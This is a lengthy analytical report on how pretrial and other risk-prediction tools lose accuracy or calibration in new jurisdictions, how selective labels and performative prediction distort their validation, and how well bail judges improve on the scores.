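Severson and colleagues suggest giving New Mexico's courts predicted probabilities alongside the scores. Three-quarters of their cases come from the Thirteenth District, so probabilities based on the combined figures would mostly describe that district. By the same rough calculation, a Santa Fe judge using them would expect about 71 per cent of defendants to appear, when 65 per cent did. Even a separate figure for each district would hide some variation. Valencia County's two magistrate courts, both in the Thirteenth District, had appearance rates of 81.7 and 76.0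 per cent.

The PSA's violence flag did worst. It flagged about 28 per cent of the roughly 620 people who had a new violent arrest or charge, and 87 per cent of the people it flagged had no such arrest or charge. Severson and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of violence and to the flag being a yes or no instead of a scale. The records may also be part of the problem. When the researchers looked up cases by hand, they classified new violence differently from the courts in 4.3 per cent of cases, which is a lot for an outcome that occurs in about 6 per cent.

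Severson and colleagues say they included only people who were released before trial, but their table of sample characteristics lists just 83.4 per cent as released. If the other 16.6 per cent were in jail throughout, they could hardly have missed court, so the true appearance rates among released people would be lower than the published ones.

The researchers also could not test the PSA by race, because race was unknown for 64.6 per cent of the sample. Severson and Ferguson had earlier found that the violence flag performed poorly for Black defendants in Bernalillo County. The statewide sample contains 78 people recorded as Black. At the average rate, about five of them would have had a new violent arrest or charge, which is too few to judge the flag's accuracy for Black defendants.

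### What the same score means elsewhere

Comparing outcomes for people with the same score in different places gives the clearest evidence on calibration. In New Jersey, 9 per cent of people with the lowest score for new arrest were charged with a new offence before trial, compared with 53 per cent of those with the highest. The New Mexico figures, which also count arrests, are 8 and 40 per cent. The lowest score therefore indicated about the same risk in both states, but the highest score indicated a lower risk in New Mexico. A New Mexico judge who relied on New Jersey's figures would overestimate the risk for the defendants most likely to face detention.

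The violence flag transferred better in relative terms. In Harris County, Texas, 10.2 per cent of flagged people and 3.6 per cent of unflagged people had a new violent arrest. In New Mexico, 12.7 per cent of flagged people and 4.7 per cent of unflagged people had a new violent arrest or charge. Flagged people had nearly three times the risk of unflagged people in both places, although the flag misses most of the people it is meant to find.

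Base rates differed more between Fulton County and Pierce County, Washington, for missed court than for new arrests. In Fulton, 16 per cent of released people missed court and 24 per cent had a new arrest. In Pierce, the figures were 32.5 and 29.3 per cent. If the counties differed only in their base rates, the odds calculation for recalibration would convert a 20 per cent risk of missing court in Fulton to about 39 per cent in Pierce. The new arrest scale would need a much smaller correction, so a county that adjusted both scales by the same factor would get at least one of them wrong.

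Adjusting for the base rate may not be enough. Each extra point on the new arrest scale raised the odds of an arrest by 51 per cent in Fulton and 31 per cent in Pierce. The PSA was also less accurate in Pierce at ranking people by their risk of missing court, with an AUC below 0.61.

In some counties, neighbouring scores on parts of the scale barely distinguish people's outcomes. Researchers in Kane County, Illinois, found no statistically significant difference in new arrests between people who scored 4 and those who scored 5, or between scores of 5 and 6. In New Mexico, 50.0 per cent of people who scored 5 on the missed-court scale appeared in court, compared with 48.5 per cent of those who scored 6. These results give almost no support for recommending harsher treatment for a 6 than for a 5.

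The same score can also indicate different risks for different groups within one county. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's summary of a 2021 study reports that in Lucas County, Ohio, Black defendants with low scores missed court more often than white defendants with low scores, while Black defendants with high scores missed court less often than white defendants with high scores. In Kentucky, researchers found that Black defendants had lower scores than white defendants who missed court at the same rate.

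### Adapting the PSA to one county

All this suggests fitting the PSA to each county. The research institute RTI International plans to test this approach by adapting the tool with local data and comparing the adapted version with the original. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, RTI will publish scoring instructions for a local version only if that version improves on the national one.

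That condition is sensible because a local version could easily be worse. The national PSA draws on 750,000 cases, while a county with 4,000 past defendants might have only a few hundred violent arrests, and a model fitted to so few can overfit. A small county is probably better off keeping the national points and replacing only the probabilities.

The new arrest scale counts a person's convictions over a lifetime. In a 2023 study in one large jurisdiction, researchers shortened that period to between one and ten years. The scale predicted just as well, and it rated a smaller share of Black defendants as high risk. Whether old convictions matter more in other places is an open question.

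### Tools that started with a few hundred people

Tools developed on narrower populations have lost more accuracy. The Level of Service tools, which probation and prison staff around the world use to rate the risk of reoffending, began with a sample of 112 residents of halfway houses in Ontario and Manitoba. *Never Going to Let You Down* (Hamilton, Kigerl and colleagues, 2024) reports that their AUC was 0.77 in that sample, averaged 0.69 elsewhere in Canada and fell to 0.61 in the United States. For violent reoffending, it was 0.65 in Canada and 0.56 in the United States, which is not far above guessing.

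The Ohio Risk Assessment System shows the same decline. Its tool for people on probation had an AUC of 0.70 among the 678 Ohioans whose records were used to build it. Indiana used the tool unchanged, and its AUC there was 0.59. Texas changed some questions and added others to suit its larger Hispanic population, and the AUC there was 0.66. Researchers call this loss of accuracy predictive shrinkage.

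Researchers disagree about why the Level of Service tools predicted less well in the United States than in Canada. Those who compiled the results from both countries suspected that American staff were less well trained and scored people less consistently. They also pointed out that Canada has a central database of criminal records. The United States does not collect outcomes centrally, so a study there may miss a new offence in another state and count a correct prediction as an error. Hamilton and colleagues reply that these explanations leave out differences in law, policy and population.

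Hamilton, Ursino and Kim's *Validating the Minnesota Level of Supervision/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI)* examined 131,899 Minnesota assessments from 2012 to 2022 and found that different staff scored people very consistently. The tool's predictions were still only weak to moderate, and it consistently overestimated risk. Inconsistent scoring therefore can't explain the poor results, although missing records might explain some of them. In July 2026, a group advising on the state's risk tools recommended developing a new one for Minnesota as a long-term goal, according to the Risk and Needs Working Group's *Updates from Risk and Needs WG* (2026).

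A meta-analysis of the Level of Service tools, covering 130,515 adults in several countries, also found that accuracy differed significantly between jurisdictions, according to a summary in Portland State University's *The Contours of Assessment*.

### Moving a tool from Washington to Tennessee

Hamilton and colleagues' experiment is the most informative of these studies because they moved one tool between two states in stages. In 2016 Tennessee's legislature gave the state's prison and probation department six months to adopt a validated risk tool. That was too short to build one from scratch, so the department turned to the developers of STRONG-R, a tool from Washington State.

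The developers had no Tennessee answers to most of STRONG-R's questions. But both states held similar records on 16 items, such as demographics and criminal history, and the developers used these to select people from Washington who resembled people in Tennessee. Before the matching, a model predicted which state a person came from with an AUC of 0.71. Afterwards the AUC was 0.52, so the two groups were nearly indistinguishable on those items. The developers then fitted a temporary version of the tool to the matched Washington group, and refitted it to Tennessee's own outcomes once the state had collected them.

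The table gives the average AUC over four outcomes: violent, property, drug and any felony reoffending.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Washington version, tested in Washington | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Washington version, tested in Tennessee | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Version fitted to matched Washington people, tested in Tennessee | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Version refitted to Tennessee outcomes | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Matching, like importance weighting, makes the old records look like the new population. Here it recovered two of the seven points lost for men and four of the nine lost for women. The developers recovered the rest only after they had outcomes for 17,689 people in Tennessee. One would expect this if people with the same history reoffended at different rates in Washington and Tennessee, in which case no reweighting of Washington's records could have solved the problem. The result doesn't prove that the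 rates differed, because 16 items leave out much of what could differ between two populations, and the developers also changed how they coded some answers for the final version.

Some of the researchers developed STRONG-R, whose selling point is customisation, and a large loss followed by a full recovery helps promote it. *Risk assessment at the policing stage* (Burghart, 2025) summarises a meta-analysis of 29 studies of tools that police use, in which studies led by a tool's developers reported notably higher accuracy than independent ones. The drop in the second row is easier to believe than the recovery in the fourth, because independent researchers have found similar drops for other tools.

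OxRec, a calculator for violent reoffending built from Swedish prison records, had an AUC of about 0.76 in Sweden and 0.68 among people leaving prison in the Netherlands. Its predicted probabilities were wrong for the Dutch population until researchers recalibrated them. The recalibrated probabilities fitted adequately, but the AUC was still 0.68.

### A welfare model and two sepsis models

Amsterdam's experience suggests that a tool's bias, as well as its accuracy, can change with the population. The city built a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation. During development, the model wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch nationals, so the developers reweighted the training data until the gap had largely disappeared. When the city tried the model on live applications, it instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women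 more often, according to a 2025 investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. The city abandoned the project.

The reweighting had balanced the errors on one set of past applicants, but a fairness test on development data, like an accuracy test, does not guarantee the same result on new applicants. The pilot was small, so chance may account for some of the reversal.

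Hospitals are a useful comparison because they keep more complete records than most jails. Epic, which sells patient record systems, supplied hospitals with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on about 38,000 stays at their own hospital in 2021 and got an AUC of 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis.

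Part of the gap arose because Epic's developers defined sepsis by billing codes, while the Michigan researchers also used clinical criteria. A model can be fairly good at predicting which patients a hospital will bill for sepsis and much worse at predicting which ones will have it. A bail tool has the same problem when counties record missed hearings differently.

A model can still rank patients well after moving from a university hospital to a community one. In a test published in 2025, Duke University's sepsis model, Sepsis Watch, had an AUC above 0.9 in each of four emergency departments at Summa Health, a hospital group in Ohio. That is far better than Epic's result, but the two tests are not directly comparable, because many people who come to an emergency department are plainly not at risk of sepsis and are easy to rank below the patients who are.

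### Does ranking last longer than calibration?

The PSA results support the common view that a model's ranking of people holds up better in a new place than its calibration does. The PSA had almost the same AUC for missed court appearances in two New Mexico districts, although the rates of missed appearances were very different. Its highest score for new arrest corresponded to quite different risks in New Jersey and New Mexico. OxRec still ranked people usefully in the Netherlands, but its probabilities needed correcting.

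The Level of Service tools are the main evidence that a tool can get worse at ranking people in a new place. Their AUC fell from 0.77 in the original Canadian sample to 0.61 in the United States, and the AUC of Ohio's tool fell from 0.70 to 0.59 in Indiana. Since an AUC of 0.5 is guessing, both lost more than half of their ability to rank people. Tools seem to keep this ability when they use a few items of criminal history and were developed with data from many places, and to lose some of it when they depend on interviews or were developed on a few hundred people from one area. This pattern is plausible but not established, because there are so few tools to compare.

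Researchers also know much less about calibration than about ranking. Most validation studies of sentencing tools report an AUC but do not compare predicted with observed rates. The New Mexico study is more thorough than most, but it does not break down outcomes by score for each district.

For a county, the more important difference is that poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. If the records are reliable, a clerk with a few hundred outcomes can work out how often people with each common score miss court. Restoring the ranking took Tennessee several years and the records of thousands of people. A county can do neither unless its jail records when it releases people.

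## How human decisions hide a model's errors in the data

Even perfect jail records cannot show whether a detained person would have missed court if released. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem*. A label is a recorded outcome, and labels are selective when they exist only for people who received a certain decision from an official. Medical researchers have studied a similar problem, verification bias, since 1983, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). Only some patients get the definitive test for a disease, so a diagnostic method's accuracy measured on those patients may not hold for everyone else.

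Outcomes are missing only for the people whom the human decision-maker refused or detained. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025), the statistician Alexander D’Amour recalls testing a model for a company that made small loans. He could look up whether a borrower repaid if a loan officer had granted a loan that the model would have refused, but there was no repayment to check if the officer had refused a loan that the model would have granted. Similarly, a court can check a tool's advice to detain someone the judge released, but not its advice to release someone the judge detained.

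### A perfect validation of a wrong score

In a hypothetical county, a tool built elsewhere estimates that each of 1,000 defendants has a 20 per cent chance of missing court. If judges released everyone, 38 per cent would miss court. The bus to the courthouse has stopped running, and the tool has no input for that. The judges know about the bus and ask each defendant how they would get to court, but nobody records the answers. They detain the 600 people with no good answer and release the other 400.

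| | People | Would miss court if released | Missed court on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 400 | 80 (20%) | 80 |
| Detained | 600 | 300 (50%) | no outcomes |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 380 (38%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |

A researcher who validates the tool on local records finds that it predicted 20 per cent would miss court and that 20 per cent did, so its calibration looks perfect. The judges corrected for the tool's error by detaining people who were likely to miss court despite their low scores. Those detentions also hid the error, because everyone whose outcome would have revealed it was in jail. Of the 600 people detained, 300 would have come to court.

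Suppose the judges read the validation report, start to trust the tool, and release half of the people they would previously have detained. Of the 700 people now released, 230 (33 per cent) miss court. If the judges follow the score completely, they release all 1,000 people, and 380 (38 per cent) miss court. The defendants and the tool have not changed, but an official who sees the rate rise from 20 to 38 per cent might conclude that defendants have become less reliable or that the tool is out of date.

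A validation on released people is most misleading where judges are best at spotting the risks that a tool misses. If the judges had instead detained 600 people at random, the 400 released would have been typical of the whole group, and the researcher would have found the true 38 per cent.

Selective labels can also distort a tool's ranking. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) considers judges who see each person's true risk and release everyone below a fixed threshold. Risk estimates based on the released people are then too low, but under some assumptions they still rank groups correctly. The ranking can fail when risk varies more within one group than another. Suppose half of young defendants have a 10 per cent risk and half have a 70 per cent risk, while every older defendant has a 30 per cent risk. Judges with a threshold of 50 per cent release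 only the lower-risk half of the young. The recorded failure rate is then 10 per cent for the young and 30 per cent for the old, although the true average risks are 40 and 30 per cent. A model trained on these records would wrongly rank older defendants as the riskier group.

### Scores that change the outcome

Officials' use of a score can also change an outcome they do record. This is called performative prediction. In the earlier example, lifts to court made a correct prediction look wrong. *Performative Prediction* (2023) credits Perdomo and others with founding the field in 2020, but the economists Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon studied the problem in the 1950s.

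More worryingly, a harmful use of a model can make the model look better. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients because of its side effects. The hospital uses a model to find the patients likely to live longest and treats only those. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, but these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who would have benefited most. Those patients then die even sooner, which raises the model's AUC.

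The same thing could happen in a court. Suppose a tool divides 1,000 released defendants into a high-risk half and a low-risk half. Giving defendants lifts to court reduces the high-risk half's chance of missing a hearing from 60 to 40 per cent and makes no difference to the low-risk half.

| | High-risk half who miss court | Low-risk half who miss court | Total who miss court | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
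| Lifts for the high-risk half | 40% | 10% | 250 | 0.70 |
| No lifts for the high-risk half | 60% | 10% | 350 | 0.77 |

Suppose a court used to offer everyone a lift and now offers lifts only to people likely to attend anyway. It moves from the first row to the second, so another 100 people miss court, but the AUC rises from 0.70 to 0.77. Suppose another court had no lifts and uses the tool to offer them to the high-risk half. It moves from the second row to the first, which prevents 100 missed hearings, but the AUC falls from 0.77 to 0.70. An official therefore cannot tell from a change in AUC whether the tool has helped without also knowing how the court treated people before and after adopting it.

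Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after its introduction, then either nobody's treatment changed or it changed only for people on whom the treatment has no effect. A tool that stays well calibrated may therefore have no effect on outcomes. The proof covers a simple setting, with a single yes-or-no feature and where either everyone or nobody got the treatment before the model was introduced. It also requires outcome data for everyone, which a bail court lacks.

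Two contradictory predictions can both be accurate. Suppose a court orders daily check-ins for anyone with a predicted risk of missing court above 30 per cent. The check-ins cost some people their jobs and make them more likely to miss court. In one group, 20 per cent miss court without check-ins and 40 per cent with them. If a tool predicts 20 per cent for this group, the court orders no check-ins and the prediction proves accurate. A tool that predicts 40 per cent also proves accurate, because the court then orders check-ins. Both tools would pass a calibration test, but twice as many people miss court when the court uses the second.

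Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, however much the predictions influence them, but adds that accurate predictions are often undesirable. This is a problem for the usual goal of research on performative prediction, which *Dissecting Performative Prediction* describes as finding models that work well on the distribution they induce. Both tools in the check-in example meet that goal.

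### When the agency's decision is the outcome

A child protection agency wants to know which children will come to harm, but it sees little of what happens in most homes. It records every foster placement, so a model's developer may use placement as a proxy for harm. But the agency largely decides placement itself, and it may base that decision partly on the model's score.

Suppose the agency receives reports about 100 families in the north of a city and 100 in the south, and ten children in each area are being harmed. A tool predicts placement for 20 per cent of the northern families and 5 per cent of the southern ones. Staff follow the scores and visit 80 northern families and 20 southern ones, and a quarter of the visits lead to a placement. The agency places 20 children from the north and five from the south, as the tool predicted, even though harm is equally common in both areas. If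 staff choose the 20 southern families at random, about eight of the ten harmed children in the south never get a visit.

This is label bias, in which the records misstate the outcome that matters. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) distinguishes it from selective labels and gives the example of police who fabricate evidence against Black people or ignore evidence against white people. The foster care data look complete because every family has a recorded outcome, whereas bail data are missing the outcomes for people who were detained.

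More inputs can make the problem worse. A count of past visits to a family would help a model predict placement because it reflects where the agency tends to look, so the model would keep it even if it had nothing to do with harm. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* describes a widely shared view that developers should use all the data they have because a model will discard whatever does not help, but this model would discard only what does not help predict placement. Real investigators presumably place children more often when they find harm, so placement carries some information about harm, but placement records alone cannot show how much.

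### Filling in outcomes from similar people

The simplest remedy for selective labels is to assume that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same recorded facts. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) did this with New York City data on 758,027 defendants. The researchers trained a model on the records of released defendants to predict missed hearings, and used a separate set of released defendants to fill in the outcomes of detained ones. In their simulation, releasing the defendants with the lowest predicted risk, at the same rate as the judges, cut missed hearings by 24.7 per cent.

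This method assumes that judges know nothing relevant beyond the records. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of judges who detain every young defendant with a gang tattoo. Tattoos are not in the records, so the method would assign tattooed defendants the failure rate of young people without tattoos. In the county with no bus, it would assign the 600 detained people a 20 per cent failure rate, repeating the tool's mistake.

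The method also needs judges to have released some people similar to those they detained. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that standard corrections for selection often fail even when the records contain everything the judges know. They propose filling the gaps with outcomes inferred from the experts' consistency. For example, if judges always detain a certain kind of defendant, an analyst could record those people as failures. This assumes the judges are right whenever they agree. In the county with no bus, recording all 600 detained people as failures would put the overall failure rate at 68 per cent, even further from the truth than the tool's 20.

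Missing outcomes also make it hard to compare groups. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) uses real outcomes for accepted people and predicted ones for rejected people to estimate how unequally a system treats groups. A county can compare release rates between groups without any outcomes, but to compare how often judges wrongly detain people in each group, it has to rely on predictions of what detained people would have done if released.

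### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Judges differ in how many people they release, and a lenient judge's records include outcomes for people whom a strict judge would have detained. Lakkaraju and colleagues use this in a method called contraction, which does not require guessing what a detained person would have done. Suppose two judges each hear 1,000 similar defendants, and one releases 900 while the other releases 800. The analyst takes the lenient judge's 900, whose outcomes are all known, and removes the 100 with the highest risk scores from the tool. The analyst then compares the number of missed hearings among the remaining 800 with the number among the strict judge's 800. If the tool's 800 missed fewer hearings, the tool chose whom to detain better than the strict judge did.

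In New York, the most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9 per cent of defendants. The next most lenient fifth had a release rate 6.6 percentage points lower and 9.9 per cent fewer missed hearings. Detaining the same number of extra defendants, starting with those at highest predicted risk, would have reduced missed hearings by 20.1 per cent.

Contraction requires that judges get similar cases, so Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges only within the same courthouse, month and day of the week, where the rota seemed to assign cases roughly at random. It also requires that lenient judges are not unusually good at using unrecorded facts, because otherwise their skill would make the tool look better than it is. To check this, the researchers trained a model only on people whom the most lenient judges had released, and found that it predicted outcomes about as well for people whom stricter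 judges had released. That supports the assumption, but the check cannot detect an unrecorded fact that leads every judge to detain, such as the gang tattoo.

The same comparison would reveal the tool's error in the county with no bus. Suppose a second judge hears 1,000 similar cases and releases 800 people, including 400 with no good way to get to court. Of the 800, 280 (35 per cent) miss court, compared with 20 per cent of the first judge's releases, although the tool gave everyone the same score. The 400 without a good way to get there account for 200 of the missed hearings, a rate of 50 per cent. If the 200 people whom neither judge would release also miss court at that rate, the true overall rate is 38 per cent.

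Researchers have since used differences between decision-makers to build models as well as test them. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) sets out when this is possible. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) applied a related approach to New York's bail judges and report that correcting for the missing outcomes made their predictions more accurate. These methods require more than one decision-maker, so a county with only one bail judge cannot use them.

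### Bounds on the missing outcomes

An analyst can find the lowest and highest possible rates of missed court dates without assuming anything about the detained people. With only the first judge's records, anywhere from none to all of the 600 detained people might have missed court if released, so the overall rate is between 8 and 68 per cent. That range includes the tool's 20 per cent and is too wide to be much use. With the second judge's records, only 200 outcomes are missing, and the range narrows to between 28 and 48 per cent. The tool's prediction is below that range, so the county could reject it without knowing why it was wrong, provided that the two judges' cases were similar.

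A moderate assumption can also narrow the range. Suppose the county assumes that detained people are at least as likely to miss court as released people with the same score, and at most three times as likely. The first judge's records then give a range of 20 to 44 per cent, and the tool is right only if the judge's extra information had no predictive value. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops bounds of this kind. The limit of three cannot be estimated from the data, so someone has to justify it on other grounds.

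Kleinberg and colleagues tested the worst case in their own simulation by assuming that everyone the most lenient judges detained would have missed court. The reduction in missed hearings was still 58.3 per cent of the original estimate. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) extends bounds to the trade-off between fairness and accuracy when judges may have seen more than the records contain. It gives exact estimates only if the records explain who has a missing outcome and every kind of person has some chance of release, assumptions that are also needed to fill in missing outcomes.

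### Showing the score to judges at random

A randomised trial can test whether a score improves judges' decisions even though the outcomes of detained people are missing. Ben-Michael and colleagues show how this works for the Dane County trial. A judge can make two kinds of error: releasing someone who misses court, or detaining someone who would have come. Nobody can count the second kind directly, but simple algebra gives the total:

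Error rate = 2 × Pr(released and misses court) + Pr(detained) − Pr(would miss court if released)

The court can count the first two terms. The last one is unknown, but chance decided which cases came with a score, so it is the same in both halves of the trial and cancels when researchers subtract one error rate from the other.

In the county with no bus, suppose the judges release 400 of every 1,000 people without the score, and 80 miss court. With the score they release 700, and 230 miss court. The difference in error rates is 2 × (0.23 − 0.08) + (0.30 − 0.60) = 0. The score causes 150 more missed hearings and prevents 150 needless detentions, which the researchers can work out without knowing the 38 per cent. Whether the score made decisions worse depends on how the county weighs a missed hearing against a needless detention. D'Amour sees this as an advantage of the method, because the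 two kinds of error often fall on different people and researchers have to state the weights openly.

The method assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision. That assumption would fail if a judge told a defendant about his high score and this frightened him into attending court.

The Dane County trial can't show exactly how well the PSA would perform if it decided alone, because neither half of the trial worked that way. The ambiguous cases are those where the judge was stricter than the tool, requiring cash when the PSA recommended a signature bond. They made up 9.4 per cent of all the cases decided without a printout. If both kinds of error count equally, D'Amour's formula for a single group of cases leaves a range of about 19 percentage points for the difference between the judge's error rate and the tool's. Combining both halves of the trial can narrow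 that range.

A trial may also fail to predict what will happen when judges see the score in every case. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) points out that the single Dane County judge saw the PSA in only half of the cases, and might have ignored it to treat everyone consistently. In one of the paper's models, a judge starts following a tool only after seeing it in more than a certain share of cases. If that share were 60 per cent, a trial that showed the score in half of cases would find no effect, but full adoption would change many decisions. In the county with no bus, the trial would show no harm, and missed hearings would then rise sharply after full adoption. One solution is to give different judges the score in different shares of their cases, but that requires many judges.

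### Outside records and random audits

Outside records can help when an outcome happened but the agency did not see it. If a child was injured in a home that nobody from the agency visited, for example, hospital records may show the injury. To use those records, the analyst must assume that families are equally likely to go to hospital with the same injury, whatever the agency decided. No outside record can show whether a detained defendant would have missed a hearing if released, because the defendant had no chance to miss it.

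When a decision prevents an outcome from being observed, experts can estimate it. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients have an observed outcome. Its evaluation uses ordinary accuracy measures for patients whose outcomes are certain and expert estimates for the others. A court could ask experienced judges how many detained people would have returned to court if released, but those judges may share the beliefs that led to the detentions.

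A random audit needs the fewest assumptions. Suppose the county with no bus releases 60 of its 600 detained people by lottery, and 30 of them miss court. The estimated failure rate for the detained group is then 50 per cent, plus or minus about 13 percentage points. Including the people already released puts the overall rate at roughly 30 to 46 per cent, which rules out the tool's figure of 20 per cent. The audit results in 30 missed hearings, but it also spares 30 people needless detention.

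IBM Research (2021) treats this as a trade-off between the harm from accepting risky cases now and the value of better decisions later. A lender can measure both in money, but a court may have no authority to release someone it considers dangerous just to collect better data. The court could limit the lottery to borderline defendants, but it would then learn nothing about the others. If judges quietly exempted the people who worried them most, they would bring back the original problem. A child protection agency has an easier option because it can visit a random sample of the families with low scores. It will learn about harm only if its staff recognise it, however.

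## When bail judges and child protection workers improve on a score

A county can use a local validation or an audit to find out how often its tool is wrong across many cases, but a judge must decide whether the tool's recommendation for one particular defendant is wrong.

### How often an override has to be right

Suppose a tool makes yes-or-no recommendations, a reviewer overrides a share o of them, and a share p of those overrides are right. With only two options, a right override turns a wrong decision into a right one, and a wrong override does the reverse. If both kinds of error cost the same, accuracy changes by:

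o·p − o·(1 − p) = o(2p − 1)

If a judge overrides 100 of 1,000 recommendations and 60 of the overrides are right, the judge corrects 60 errors and makes 40 new ones, which raises accuracy by two percentage points. If only 40 are right, accuracy falls by two points.

A judge's overrides must be right at least half the time to avoid lowering accuracy, which is hard when the tool is usually right. If the tool is right in 80 per cent of cases, a judge who overrides it at random is right in only 20 per cent of those overrides, and doing this in a tenth of cases lowers overall accuracy by six percentage points. To break even, the judge needs a warning sign that is four times as common among the tool's mistakes as among its correct recommendations.

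A weaker sign is enough to justify overriding a tool that has lost accuracy in a new place. If the tool is right in only 65 per cent of cases there, the sign has to be just under twice as common among its mistakes as among its correct predictions. A judge who relies on a sign that is three times as common is right in 43 per cent of overrides in the first county and 62 per cent in the second, so the same habit lowers accuracy in the first county, where the tool works well, and raises it in the second. Evidence that judges do harm when they override a good local tool therefore doesn't show what would happen when they override an imported one.

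The break-even point also moves when one kind of error is worse than the other. If a county thinks a needless detention is three times as bad as a missed hearing, it makes sense for a judge to override a recommendation to release someone only when the person has more than a 75 per cent chance of missing court, and to override a recommendation to detain whenever the person has more than a 25 per cent chance of attending.

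### Private information and the broken leg

A reviewer can beat a good tool by using information that the tool lacks. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A formula uses a professor's habits to predict that he will probably go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction.

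Economists call such facts private information, meaning that the human decision-maker has them and the algorithm does not. The broken leg is an unusually easy case. It is too rare for the formula's data to cover, and anyone can tell without statistics how it changes the prediction and that it outweighs everything else. In a bail court, a similar case is a defendant who will be in surgery on the day of the hearing.

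Most of the extra facts in a bail file are weaker evidence than a broken leg. A judge may notice that a defendant has no telephone number and conclude that the court will struggle to reach him. How much this raises the risk is a statistical question that the judge has to answer from memory. The fact may also overlap with something the tool has already counted, such as past missed hearings. A judge who treats every missing telephone number as decisive will override the tool often, and most of those overrides will be wrong.

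### Sixty-two bail judges

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) measured how well bail judges improve on a score, using 37,855 cases from a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city had built its scoring tool from its own defendants' records and updated it several times, so the judges were reviewing the tool in the population it was made for.

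The tool recommended detention in about 16 per cent of cases. Judges released 54 per cent of those defendants and detained 12 per cent of the people the tool recommended releasing. Overall, they overrode it in 18 per cent of cases. Judges generally decided before the hearing, from a written report that listed the scores, the criminal history behind them, details of the charge, and sometimes a pretrial officer's concerns. The defendant then appeared by video from the jail for less than five minutes, usually with no prosecutor present.

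A judge might override the tool because she wants to release more people, or because she disagrees with it about who is risky. To isolate the second reason, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 85 per cent of defendants, they asked how many of the 85 per cent with the lowest scores would have missed court or been arrested. A judge who differs from the tool only in leniency will match it on this test.

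Some of those low-scoring people were in jail, so their outcomes were missing. The court's rota assigned judges more or less at random within a shift, so the researchers could plot each judge's release rate against the share of released people who missed court or were arrested, and extend the line to a judge who releases everyone. They estimated that 14.7 per cent of all defendants would have missed court or been arrested if released. Among the people the judges did release, the figure was 15.9 per cent.

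The judges' choices were slightly worse than releasing people at random. Releasing everyone would have lowered the failure rate but, because more people would have been released, raised the number of failures from about 132 to 147 per 1,000 defendants.

About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the tool at the same release rate, and the other 10 per cent did better. Some 69 per cent did worse than a random choice. The standard error is 6 percentage points for the 90 per cent figure, which is fairly secure, and 14 for the 69 per cent figure, which is much less so. On average, the failure rate among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the tool.

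These figures give a rough estimate of p. Of every 1,000 defendants, the judges released about 830, and 2.4 per cent of 830 is 20 extra failures. Because the tool recommends the same number of releases, the judges also jailed 20 more people who would have caused no trouble, which makes 40 extra errors. Of the 180 overrides, about 70 were therefore right and 110 wrong, so p was about 0.39. The estimate treats the judges as a single judge who releases as many people as the tool recommends. Their average is close to that number, but individual judges vary.

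The result was similar when the researchers counted only missed hearings, only arrests or only violent arrests, and when they weighted each failure by its cost to society. But it depends on comparing judges with one another. Without that comparison, the share of judges who did worse than the tool could be anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent, because of the missing outcomes.

### What the better judges did differently

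The better judges seem to have differed from the others in how they used private information. They overrode the tool no less often, and they used its inputs in the same way. When the researchers modeled each group's usual decisions from those inputs, the two models performed almost identically. But the better judges did better than the model of their own decisions, while the others did worse than theirs.

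The weaker judges were much less likely than the better judges to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither predicted failure particularly well. They were more likely to release people with a charge of violence against an adult, which did predict failure. In a survey, they put more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the better judges put more on mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford to pay. Years of experience, political affiliation and a law degree made no detectable difference. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

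The data were too noisy to rate individual judges reliably, so the "high-skill" group contains every judge whose estimated chance of being worse than the tool was below 90 per cent. Even a judge with an 80 per cent chance of being worse would qualify. The group still beat the tool by 1.5 percentage points on average, and judges' performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half reasonably well (a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise).

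The better judges also may not have been better at predicting risk. They were 13 percentage points more likely to order supervision before trial and 9 points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions. If supervision and treatment prevent some failures, those judges would have lower failure rates even if their predictions were no better.

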